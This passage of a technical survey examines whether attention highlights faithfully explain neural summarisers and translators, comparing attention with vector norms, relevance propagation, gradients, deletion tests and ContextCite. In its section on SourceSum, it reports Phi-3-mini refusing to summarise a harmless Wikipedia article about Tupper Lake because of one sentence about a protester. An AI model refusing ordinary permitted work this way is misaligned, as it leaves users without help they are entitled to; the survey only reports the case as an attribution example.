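where $g_w$, $u_w$ and $k_w$ are combinations of trained parameters and stay the same for every article. A highlight displays $a_i^t$ and leaves out the number it multiplies, $u_w^\top h_i$, which measures how far the state at position $i$ favours the word $w$. That number can be negative. Heavy attention to such a state lowers the score of "beat", and the display shades it as darkly as any other.

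The display also leaves out the term $g_w^\top s_t$. Suppose the decoder state alone puts "beat" 4 points ahead of the next-best word and the source terms add 1 more. The odds for "beat" are then about 148 to 1, compared with about 55 to 1 without the source terms, so the model would almost certainly write the same word either way. The decoder state still contains source information. In networks of this type it usually starts from the encoder's final states, and it changes with everything the decoder has written since.

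### Mixed encoder states

An attention weight applies to the vector at a position, and that vector holds more than the word printed there. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much information about the word the vector keeps. They used BERT, a transformer encoder with 12 layers, and 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the vector at a position back to the word's input vector, then looked for the nearest input word in the same text. This recovered 93% of the tokens from the last layer, compared with about 2% expected from guessing.

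Their other measurement gives a less comfortable picture for anyone reading highlights. They took the gradient of each later vector $e_j$ with respect to every input word $x_i$, which measures how much $e_j$ would move if $x_i$ changed slightly, and turned the sizes into shares:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The median share of the word at the vector's own position was 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% after six and 10.7% after twelve. In the last two layers, some other word had the largest share in 30% of cases.

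These results are compatible because a vector can carry enough of "victorious" for a trained map to identify the word while still depending mostly on the words around it. In a text of 58 tokens, 10.7% is about six times an even share of 1.7%. Brunner and colleagues also found that the nearest neighbours supply most of the context at every depth, so a darkly highlighted word is probably better evidence about a phrase than about the word itself. Brunner and colleagues list the work of Baan and colleagues, who built the transformer version of See's display, among the studies that assume without justification that attention to a position is attention to its word.

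The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, split each layer's output into one vector per input and measured how close each came to the total. In a six-layer German–English translation model, 41% of the final encoder state came from the word at the same position, and in a 12-layer multilingual model more than 47% did. They report a close match between their curves and an earlier estimate based on mutual information. Brunner and colleagues used different networks and a different method, so the gap between the two groups' results can't be attributed to either difference alone. By both estimates, more than half of the state comes from other words. Neither group measured an LSTM encoder like See and colleagues'.

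### The length of the weighted vector

Suppose one source position has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 5. They contribute vectors of length 0.6 and 1.5. The display makes the first word twice as dark, although the second adds two and a half times as much to the average.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, built an analysis on this arithmetic. In a transformer, a head first transforms each input vector $x_j$ into $f(x_j)$ and then outputs

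$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight. They propose measuring $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of what actually enters the sum, and they compared it with the plain weights on 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT.

The correction is usually modest for ordinary words. Their vector lengths typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average, so a ratio of five to one is extreme, although lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head with the widest spread. The correction is much larger for full stops, commas and the separator that marks the end of a passage. These draw very large weights, but their vectors are short, so the products are generally small. Weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words, so for the separator one largely cancels the other.

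Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for an earlier idea that a head puts its weight on the separator when it has no information to collect. The weights must sum to 1, and weight on a short vector adds little to the output. Xu and colleagues had handled the same problem in BART by discarding the source tokens that received the most attention. Using vector lengths allows a less arbitrary correction. The more frequent a word was in BERT's training text, the shorter its vector also tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while its attention weight hardly depended on frequency (0.06). A display of weights will therefore tend to overstate the contribution of common words like "the".

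The vector's length alone doesn't show whether it raised the summary word's score. In the score formula above, a long state at right angles to $u_w$ adds nothing to the score of $w$, and two long states pointing opposite ways cancel. The norm measures the size of a position's contribution to the average, before the later layers determine which parts of it affect the output.

Different weights can even produce the same average. If the vector at a third position lies halfway between the other two, weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give the same result as weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can always give the same output in a transformer head once the text has at least two tokens more than the head's vectors have dimensions. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so for a source of 1,000 tokens there are at least 935 independent directions in which the weights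 could shift slightly without changing the head's output. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect and call the remainder "effective attention". Its correlation with raw attention falls as texts get longer, and it lacks the peak that raw attention has on BERT's separator token in the middle layers.

The proof does not apply to See and colleagues' network, at least at the context vector, because its encoder states have 512 dimensions (256 for each direction) and it processes only the first 400 tokens of an article. Some of its states may still be nearly interchangeable, for instance where an article repeats itself.

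### Attention beside the matching word

Translation is a good test of whether attention falls on the right word, because most words in a translation have an identifiable counterpart in the source. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared attention with the output of fast-align, a statistical program that pairs up words in translated texts. The paper measured how often the source word that fast-align chose had the highest attention weight, and how much of the total weight fell on the aligned words.

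| Language paired with English | Highest weight on aligned word, into English | Highest weight on aligned word, from English | Share of weight on aligned words, into English | Share of weight on aligned words, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |

In Koehn and Knowles's German–English example, every attention peak appears to be one position away from the matching word, yet the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation. They called the case an outlier but had seen equally large divergences under other data conditions.

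Mixing makes such a shift possible, whatever caused it. If the state next to "victorious" contains enough information about "victorious", the decoder can use that state instead, and the training loss doesn't penalise this. But a pointer that is one position off copies the wrong word, which the loss does penalise, so a constant offset is unlikely in a pointer-generator that copies most of its output.

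Some of the mismatch may not be an error. Koehn and Knowles point out that attention to the subject and object can help translate a verb. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, likewise attribute departures from word alignment to attention on context words that influence the translation. A display that highlighted "Germany" and "Argentina" for the generated word "beat" would look wrong to someone expecting a synonym, but it might be more faithful than one that highlighted the synonym.

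Kobayashi and colleagues found a different kind of displacement in a German–English transformer. When the decoder had just generated "a" and was generating "student", heads in the early layers put their weight on the German for "a", and only heads in the later layers put it on the German for "student". The researchers scored each layer by its alignment error rate, which is lower when the layer's alignment is closer to a reference alignment.

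| Source word compared with | Weights, best layer | Vector lengths, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| The word about to be written | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word just written | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Lengths beat weights in both rows, and the best layer for the word just written also beat fast-align, which scored 28.4. The gap between the rows is larger, though. If a user pointed at "student", a display built on an early layer would show the source of the word before it. Only transformers raise the problem of choosing among layers and heads. Koehn and Knowles saw their off-by-one pattern in a recurrent network, so this finding doesn't explain theirs, though the resemblance is suggestive.

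Like Shen and colleagues' benchmark, these scores come closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. Ferrando and colleagues note that resembling a human alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

### What the decoder adds

One article summarised by See and colleagues' plain attention model quotes Nigeria's new president as confident that his administration can "thwart criminals and others contributing to nigeria's instability". The model generated a summary saying he was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy", replacing "thwart" with a word that has nearly the opposite effect. Even so, its attention may have been on the right source words.

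Each layer of a transformer decoder updates its current vector by adding the output of attention, so if that output is small, the vector passes through almost unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues found that the translation models they studied keep the output small by attending to the end-of-sentence marker and the final punctuation mark. A highlighted full stop may therefore mean that the decoder is continuing from its own previous words. Researchers need deletion experiments to count how often a summariser generates words without using the source, but another family of methods tries to estimate from a single run how much the source and the previous words each contributed.

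Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the score of the chosen word and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every input has a portion. If a neuron's value is the sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, each input gets a part of the neuron's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Practical versions add terms for biases and a small number to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4, from contributions of 3 and 1, and a relevance of 2. The inputs then get 1.5 and 0.5. If the contributions were 5 and −1, the inputs would get 2.5 and −0.5. The total is 2 in both cases, so the method can give proportions, whereas an attention display can only divide weight among the source words. At the input layer, the program adds up the relevance of all the numbers in a word's input vector.

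In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to divide the credit for each prediction between the source and the words already written. The source got 100% of the credit for the first word, because no translated words existed yet. Its share then fell as the translation grew, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence marker. When they replaced the words already written with an unrelated sentence, the source share fell sharply at every position, even after a single wrong word. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

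The proportions depend on which of LRP's several rules is used to divide the relevance. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions. They also tried weighting positive and negative contributions equally, but rejected that setting because they saw no "reasonable contribution patterns" in the maps. Because they chose the rule by how plausible its results looked, their exact shares are less trustworthy than whether those shares rise or fall.

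### Relevance maps for a summariser

Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to See and colleagues' plain attention model, which they retrained on CNN/Daily Mail. The model could not copy words from the source, so it generated every word from its vocabulary. They made one relevance map of the source for each summary word, stopping after 50 words because the summaries often repeated themselves beyond that point.

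The 50 maps for any one article were almost identical. In an article about a plane crash, the map for the second summary word, "the", differed only marginally from the map for the 25th, "investigation", although the attention weights changed drastically from word to word between them. Tuckey and colleagues call the maps uncorrelated with attention, but they report no correlation coefficient and leave measuring the correlation to future work. The maps hardly changed when they removed the relevance that reached the encoder through attention.

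They concluded that attention can mislead as an explanation. They argued that most of the information passes from the encoder to the decoder through the decoder's state, and that attention only slightly adjusts how the decoder uses it. The score formula allows for this. If $g_w^\top s_t$ is large and the source terms are small, shading the source words by $a_i^t$ shows only the smaller part of the score.

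The experiment with the removed relevance is weaker support than it looks. Tuckey and colleagues removed the attention route only from the LRP calculation, and the summariser itself had run with attention intact. If LRP had assigned little relevance to that route in the first place, removing it would barely change the maps. The result is therefore another form of the first finding. Only a change to the running model can test whether it would have written the same words without attention.

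LRP may also have understated attention's contribution. Tuckey and colleagues started from the score before softmax, and much of that score can be common to all words. In an invented example, "beat" scores 12, with 10 from the decoder state and 2 from the context vector, while "lost" scores 10.5, with 10 from the decoder state and 0.5 from the context vector. LRP would attribute 83% of the score for "beat" to the decoder state. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and the whole 1.5-point lead comes from the context vector. Maps dominated by the common part would look alike for every summary word, even if attention determined which word was chosen.

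An LSTM often multiplies a piece of information by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it passes. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) give all the relevance to the information and none to the gate, reasoning that the gate has already affected how much relevance arrives. Tuckey and colleagues applied this rule to attention, where the weight presumably acts as the gate. A word can then receive relevance because the model averaged its state, but not because it influenced the attention weights.

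That omission can matter. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes a small game in which coins bring a reward only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The relevance maps highlight the moneybag when the rule lets relevance through the gate. In a summariser, an early word that identifies the text as a sports report might play the same role as the moneybag.

Work on image classifiers gives another reason to doubt LRP. It belongs to a group of methods that alter the ordinary backward pass, and *When Explanations Lie* (2019) argues that many of them do not explain decisions faithfully. It cites several earlier studies in which the maps barely depended on which class was being explained. For a summariser, each vocabulary word is a class, so the same fault would explain the 50 near-identical maps. More recently, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through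 Alignment Perspective* (2025) described methods in this group whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised, although its decisions change drastically. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many such failures to choices that researchers leave unstated when they specify an attribution. These findings do not show that the particular rule Tuckey and colleagues used is faulty. Randomising their summariser's weights would have been an informative control, but they do not report doing so.

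The summariser also performed poorly. Its summary of the plane crash article includes "was found in a crash on the board flight", with an unknown-word marker as the subject, and then states twice that "the video was found by a source close to the investigation". Tuckey and colleagues describe the summaries as far from valid, picking up little more than the general subject. A network that has learnt only an article's topic might well use the source in the same way for every word it generates. The maps could then be right about this network, but we could learn little from them about a better one. Arras and colleagues had warned that LRP explanations can only be "as good as" the network.

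Tuckey and colleagues checked their maps by deleting words from the input. They averaged the absolute relevance of each source word over the 50 maps, deleted the highest-ranked 7% of words (28 words in a 400-word input), and compared the result with deleting the lowest-ranked 7%. For the plane crash article, the model only repeated the unknown-word marker when the top words were deleted, but still wrote about the video when the bottom words were deleted. For another article, on executions in Pakistan, both deletions changed the summary and neither was clearly worse. They report that some texts passed this test and others failed, but don't say how many. The maps for the texts that failed looked no different from the maps for those that passed.

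Tuckey and colleagues had tried other ways of averaging and kept absolute values because these seemed to give the best results, so the check may make the maps look somewhat better than they are. Deletion is also an imperfect test, since *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) found that scoring words by removing them can give inconsistent results even on a toy task with one hidden unit. More importantly, Tuckey and colleagues didn't run the same deletions with words ranked by attention. If those had damaged the summaries more than the LRP deletions did, the mismatch would have counted against the relevance maps, and if less, against attention. They tested only the LRP ranking, which failed on some texts, so the disagreement shows that at least one of the methods misdescribes this network, or that they measure different things, but not which.

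## Deleting source words to find out what a summary word depends on

When Tuckey and colleagues deleted their top-ranked source words, they let the network write a new summary and judged the damage by eye. A more exact deletion test keeps the summary fixed. The experimenter takes the words the model has already written, $y_{<t}$, and the word it wrote next, $y_t$, removes one word or sentence $s_i$ from the source $x$, and computes how far the probability of that same next word falls:

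$$\Delta_i = \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x \setminus s_i, y_{<t})$$

If the model could rewrite the summary after each deletion, one early change could alter all the later words, leaving nothing to compare. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so a drop of 0.69 in log-probability means the probability has halved, whether it started at 0.8 or at 0.008. Log-probabilities also add up across words, so the same formula works for a whole summary sentence.

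Suppose a model has written "Germany" and gives "beat" a probability of 0.60. The source has three sentences, and all the figures are invented.

| Source sentence | Total attention | $P$("beat") without it | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Germany emerge victorious in 2-0 win against Argentina on Saturday. | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| 2. Argentina had not lost since March. | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
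| 3. The teams will meet again in June. | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.05 |

Attention ranks the sentences 3, 1, 2, and deletion ranks them 1, 2, 3. The third sentence may have drawn half the attention because it contains the article's last full stop. Deleting it makes "beat" slightly more likely, so its drop is negative. The attention column correctly reports the mixing proportions, but a reader who took it as a ranking of reasons would put first the only sentence whose deletion did not make "beat" less likely.

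### Gradients as a shortcut

Deleting words one at a time takes a run of the network for every source word, plus one for the intact source, so an article of 400 tokens needs 401 runs. Gradients are much cheaper. Write $F$ for the log-probability of the summary word and $e_i$ for the input vector of source word $i$. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of $F$ with respect to every $e_i$ at once. If $F$ were a straight line, shrinking the vector to zero would lower it by

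$$e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

and this product, often called gradient times input, serves as an estimate of the deletion effect.

The estimate fails where the network's response levels off. Suppose $F$ rises by 3 while a word's vector grows from nothing to half its strength, then stays flat. At full strength the slope is 0, so the word gets a score of 0, yet removing it would cost 3. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline input $e'$, typically a text made entirely of mask tokens, to the real one:

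$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 6 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 3 and the word gets the right score. The scores of all the source words add up to the difference in $F$ between the real source and the baseline. A program approximates the integral with a few dozen steps, which still takes far fewer runs than one per word.

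Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object to gradients in general because a gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know what happens if a word is removed. A gradient predicts the effect of removal well only if the model is roughly linear all the way from the original input to the one without the word, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. Integrated gradients address part of this objection, but they require running the network on scaled-down vectors that correspond to no word.

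### Words that need no source

Xu and Durrett, two of the three researchers on the entropy study of BART and PEGASUS, later deleted the entire source. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021), they first set out to find which summary words depended on the article at all. They let the full summariser write its summary, then had four versions of BART predict each next word from the summary so far.

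| Version | Fine-tuned to summarise | Source it receives |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{LM}_\emptyset$ | no | none |
| $S_\emptyset$ | yes | none |
| $S_{\text{part}}$ | yes | selected words or sentences |
| $S_{\text{full}}$ | yes | the whole article |

To compare two versions of the model, they added up the absolute differences between their probabilities over the whole vocabulary, $D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$. This distance is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with nothing in common. If the full model gives "Cameron" a probability of 0.99 and the plain language model gives it 0.01, the distance is at least 1.96. They had tried KL divergence, which is more common, but found it unstable with such a large vocabulary.

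Each word piece in a summary then becomes a point on a map, whose two coordinates are the full model's distance from the language model without input and its distance from the summariser without input. Xu and Durrett divided the map into regions by eye, but the exact borders matter little because most points lie in the corners or along the edges. The shares of points in each region on XSum were as follows.

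| Region | Distance to $\text{LM}_\emptyset$ | Distance to $S_\emptyset$ | Share of word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions without input agree with the full model | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 | 17.6% |
| Neither agrees, so the word needs the source | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 69.6% |
| Only the plain language model agrees | 0–0.5 | 1.5–2 | 2.5% |
| Only the fine-tuned summariser agrees | 1.5–2 | 0–0.5 | 2.1% |

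About 8% of the word pieces fall in the gaps between regions.

In one XSum summary, David Cameron urges Londoners to vote Conservative in the mayoral election and calls "Labour's Sadiq Khan" Jeremy Corbyn's man. After "David", the language model without the article gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.01 and the full model gave it 0.99, so the name came from the article. After "Sadiq", both gave "Khan" 0.99. An attention display could well highlight "Mr Khan" in the article, and a reader who checked would find the name there, even though the model would have written "Khan" without the article.

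About half of the words that neither version needed the article to produce are prepositions and determiners. Another 13.5% are nouns, and many of the remaining words complete a fixed name, such as "Nations" after "United".

One odd example from the two small regions is the CNN/Daily Mail summary beginning "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". The plain language model gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 without seeing the article. The fine-tuned summariser, also without the article, expected the singer Kylie Minogue with the same probability. Xu and Durrett found the confidence in "Jenner" suspicious, so they searched OpenWebText, a public crawl of web pages, for the test data. They found 512 of the 11,490 CNN/Daily Mail test examples (4.46%) in it and concluded that the language model had probably memorised some articles and their summaries. They couldn't check BART's own training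 data, so the evidence is strong but circumstantial. The article on Gail Scott contains almost the same sentence as the summary, so any test based on matching text would classify "Jenner" as copied.

The fourth region contains words that the model produces from patterns learned in fine-tuning. About 0.5% of XSum's training summaries begin "In our series of letters from African journalists", and the fine-tuned model can produce the phrase without being given an article. In XSum's training summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% in CNN/Daily Mail. See and colleagues had suspected something similar about "X beat Y" in sports reports, and this kind of map could be used to test that.

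Xu and Durrett note that if a model without the source predicts the same word, the source was unnecessary for that prediction, but the full model may still have used it. The summariser's predictions without input are also somewhat doubtful, because it was not trained to work that way. Xu and Durrett therefore fine-tuned another BART on empty inputs and compared its predictions with those of the summariser without input. The most probable word was the same in 55% of cases, which they consider reasonable, but the models disagree often enough that individual points on the map could move.

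### Attention against its rivals

For the summary words that do need the article, Xu and Durrett compared attention with competing methods using the same deletions, a comparison missing from Tuckey and colleagues' study. Each method ranked the source words, and they then either showed the model only the top-ranked text or hid that text and showed the rest. They did both with single tokens (up to 16) and with whole sentences (up to four). If a ranking is good, the summary word becomes likely again when the model receives only the top-ranked text, and unlikely when it receives only the rest.

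Their "occlusion" is the one-at-a-time deletion test, except that it replaces each token with a mask. For attention, they pooled the last layer's heads and ignored special tokens such as the start marker. One baseline picked text at random, and the other picked it from the beginning of the article. The table gives the average change in the loss, $-\log P$, on XSum, and larger numbers are better in every column.

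| Ranking | Showing tokens | Masking tokens | Showing sentences | Removing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.78 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Start of article | 0.79 | 0.13 | 2.63 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 1.27 | 1.12 | 3.19 | 1.28 |
| Attention | 1.47 | 1.24 | 3.12 | 1.14 |
| Gradient times input | 1.58 | 1.24 | 3.19 | 1.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.75 | 1.39 | 3.26 | 1.30 |

Attention beat both baselines throughout and beat occlusion on tokens, but integrated gradients beat it in every column. The geometric mean probability of the model's word was about 1% with no source and 40% with the full source. Showing one random sentence raised it to 5%, showing attention's top sentence raised it to about 15%, and showing integrated gradients' top sentence raised it to about 19%. Highlighting by last-layer attention in BART would therefore point readers to roughly the right part of the article,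 though integrated gradients would do this better with a moderate amount of computation.

Occlusion's weak result on tokens is hard to explain when only one token is masked. If the ranking and the test mask a token in the same way, no other method can find a single token whose removal raises the loss more. As expected, no method beat occlusion at choosing a single sentence. But masking occlusion's top token raised the loss from 0.92 to only 1.30, while masking the top token by integrated gradients raised it to 1.56, so the ranking and the test presumably masked tokens slightly differently. This may be partly because Xu and Durrett extend the selection to neighbouring word pieces, so that the model can't infer half a name from the other half. The result is easier to explain when several tokens are masked, because the words with the largest individual effects need not have the largest combined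 effect.

A single shade of blue can't show whether a source token was sufficient for a summary word or necessary for it, and the "Cameron" summary has an example of each without the other. For "Cameron", the top-ranked source token, "minister", was sufficient but not necessary. Showing the model that token alone raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90, but masking it in the full article left the probability at 0.99. For "Sadiq", the top-ranked token, "Khan", was necessary, or nearly so, but not sufficient. Masking it lowered the probability of "Sadiq" from 0.97 to 0.38, but showing it alone had no effect on the probability.

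Some summary words depend on two source sentences together. When Xu and Durrett showed the summariser one sentence at a time, the best single sentence gave the word a probability of at least 0.69 in three quarters of cases on XSum, and at least 0.95 on CNN/Daily Mail. They then searched for words that no single sentence made likely, and found that a pair of sentences raised the probability by at least 0.5 over either alone in 16.7% of the CNN/Daily Mail cases and 6.0% of the XSum cases. Most of these cases came at the start of a summary, where the model was still selecting content. In others, the model combined information from both sentences. In one such summary, the dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin says she will retire after the Rio Olympics, but in the article her horse is the one retiring. The first sentence, about the gold medals she and the horse had won, and the second, about the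 horse's last Olympics, each gave the word under study a probability of 0.01 or less. Together they gave it 0.63, so the test correctly identified what the model had combined to produce the false statement.

### Many random deletions at once

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extends the deletion test to language models that receive the article in a prompt. The method removes about half of the sentences at random, rather than one at a time, and records the probability of the original summary sentence. It repeats this with other random selections, then fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from which sentences were removed.

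Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays in and 0 if it goes, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the summary sentence given what remains. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, so ContextCite predicts their log-odds:

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of sentence $i$. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences matter for any one statement. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. With $k$ relevant sentences out of $d$, theory suggests that the number of runs needed grows only like $k \log d$. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text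 of 98 sentences.

Two measures are used to evaluate a set of sentence scores. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how much less likely the statement becomes when the $k$ highest-scoring sentences are removed together. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the whole ranking. For new random selections of sentences, it measures the rank correlation between the summed scores of the sentences kept and the actual probabilities of the statement. An LDS of 1 means that the scores correctly rank all the sampled deletions by how much they lower the statement's probability. A method that finds the most important sentence but ranks the rest wrongly could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

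Attention was one of the methods that Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared with ContextCite. They scored each source sentence by adding up the attention it received from the words of the statement, averaged over all heads and layers. They tested two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on news summarisation with CNN/Daily Mail and on two question-answering collections. Attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did "quite poorly" with Phi-3-mini. They describe this pattern for the three collections together and conclude that attention is not consistently reliable for finding the source sentences a statement depends on.

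ContextCite's lead over attention is less informative than it seems, because ContextCite learns from random deletions and LDS tests it on more of them. The difference between the two models is harder to dismiss, because attention weights were turned into scores the same way for both. Good results for an attention display on one model therefore don't guarantee good results on another. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a more limited test on the larger Llama-3-70B, where ContextCite again did better than the methods they compared it with.

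ContextCite worked less well for single words than for sentences. On DROP, a question-answering dataset, it matched or beat its rivals at the word level, but its LDS was lower than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do, so a sum of separate effects fits them badly. Most attention displays shade single words, so deletion provides a less clear check on them than it would on displays that shaded whole sentences.

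At 32 runs per summary, the method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the summary, although the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in it. Researchers have since worked mainly on reducing this computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists methods that reuse stored computations, delete whole sections before single sentences, or substitute a smaller model. It also studies how many runs are needed to approximate all the one-at-a-time deletion effects with a guarantee. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a combination of attention weights to predict deletion effects. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) instead uses the sentences that ContextCite ranks as influential to guide the writing of long summaries.

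### Sentences that cover for each other

Repetition in news articles is a serious problem for deleting one sentence at a time. Suppose two sentences both report that Germany won, and the log-odds of "beat" are 2 if the model receives at least one of them and −2 if it receives neither. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, but removing both lowers the probability of "beat" from 0.88 to 0.12.

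Random deletions sometimes remove both sentences, so they can detect this. The straight line that best fits the four possible cases gives each sentence a weight of 2, correctly showing that both matter. But it predicts log-odds of 3 with both sentences, 1 with one and −1 with neither, when the true values are 2, 2 and −2. The method also works less well as the number of copies grows. If five sentences report the win, each matters only when the other four are gone, which seldom happens with random deletion, so its weight falls to 0.25. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear formula to fail in this situation, and recommend setting aside a few deletions to check its predictions before trusting it.

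Redundancy also affects attempts to tell whether a model took a fact from the source or remembered it from training. A small deletion effect can mean that the model already knew the fact, as with "Khan" after "Sadiq". *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) turns this into a rule for AttriBoT, a method that approximates one-at-a-time deletion. The rule discards negative scores and converts the rest into shares of their total. With $k$ passages, any passage with a share of at least $1/k$ counts as support the model took from the text, and the others count as covered mainly by knowledge in its weights. If no passage has a positive score, the rule assigns all of them to the model's own knowledge. It would therefore wrongly conclude that the model had relied on memory for the two sentences about Germany's win.

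Keeping the earlier part of the summary fixed hides another kind of dependence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", based on a text that gives the year of birth. Deleting the year from the source may hardly affect the second sentence, because it follows from the first, even though the first relied on the source. Counting such indirect effects requires letting the model rewrite the summary, which makes the results less comparable. If the summary stays fixed, a zero from the deletion test means only that the model did not need this piece of source to produce the word, given everything else it had, including its own earlier words.

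### Inputs the model never saw

Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. A summariser may then write something different because of this change in meaning, and the deletion score for the missing sentence will include that difference.

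Madsen and colleagues object more broadly that a model that has never processed a text with a word missing has to extrapolate, so its output may reflect how it handles strange inputs more than what the missing word contributed. They therefore set two conditions for calling an attribution faithful. Agreement requires the scores to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and validity requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model's training supports. Ordinary deletion tests can meet the first condition and fail the second. They propose changing the training. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct texts in which random tokens have been replaced by a mask, so a text with a masked word is a kind of input the model was trained on, and the mask gives it no information about the word at that position.

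For existing summarisers, the objection that deletion creates inputs unlike the training data can be partly answered. Xu and Durrett mask single tokens instead of deleting them because BART's pretraining included masked text. Whole sentences can be removed without breaking the grammar, and what remains is still much like a news article. Xu and Durrett also found that the attribution methods compared similarly whether the model received grammatical text or isolated tokens. One would expect the two settings to disagree more if strange inputs explained the results. They admit that the model was never trained on an empty source, so the objection applies more strongly to their map than to their sentence tests.

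The objection also doesn't show that attention weights are a faithful explanation. Under the definition that Madsen and colleagues use, they could be one only if they predicted the effects of some valid intervention.

### Sentences that people mark

An easier way to evaluate highlights is to ask people which source sentences the summary came from. Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024) built the SourceSum benchmark this way in *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*. Expert annotators read a document and its summary, marked each sentence that "would be valuable in writing the summary", and then said whether they could write the summary from those sentences alone. The annotators agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.8 for both tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement).

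Annotators' marks record which sentences support a summary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this corroborative attribution and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which means finding the sentences that caused the model to write what it did. In one of their tests, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. That sentence seems to have caused the refusal, though no annotator would mark it as support for one.

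SourceSum tests several methods against the annotators' marks. The deletion test removes a sentence and measures how much the summary's perplexity rises. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, so within one summary this ranks sentences in the same order as the drop in log-probability. The attention scores are the decoder's weights on the source, averaged over words, heads and layers. SimCSE and BERTScore measure similarity of meaning, and LexRank picks the sentences most central to the article without using the summary. The table gives each method's mean average precision on PEGASUS summaries, where a score of 1 means that the method ranks every marked sentence above every unmarked one.

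| Method | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (perplexity gain) | 0.775 | 0.814 |
| Similarity (SimCSE) | 0.702 | 0.847 |
| Similarity (BERTScore) | 0.688 | 0.854 |
| LexRank | 0.530 | 0.423 |
| Attention | 0.476 | 0.354 |

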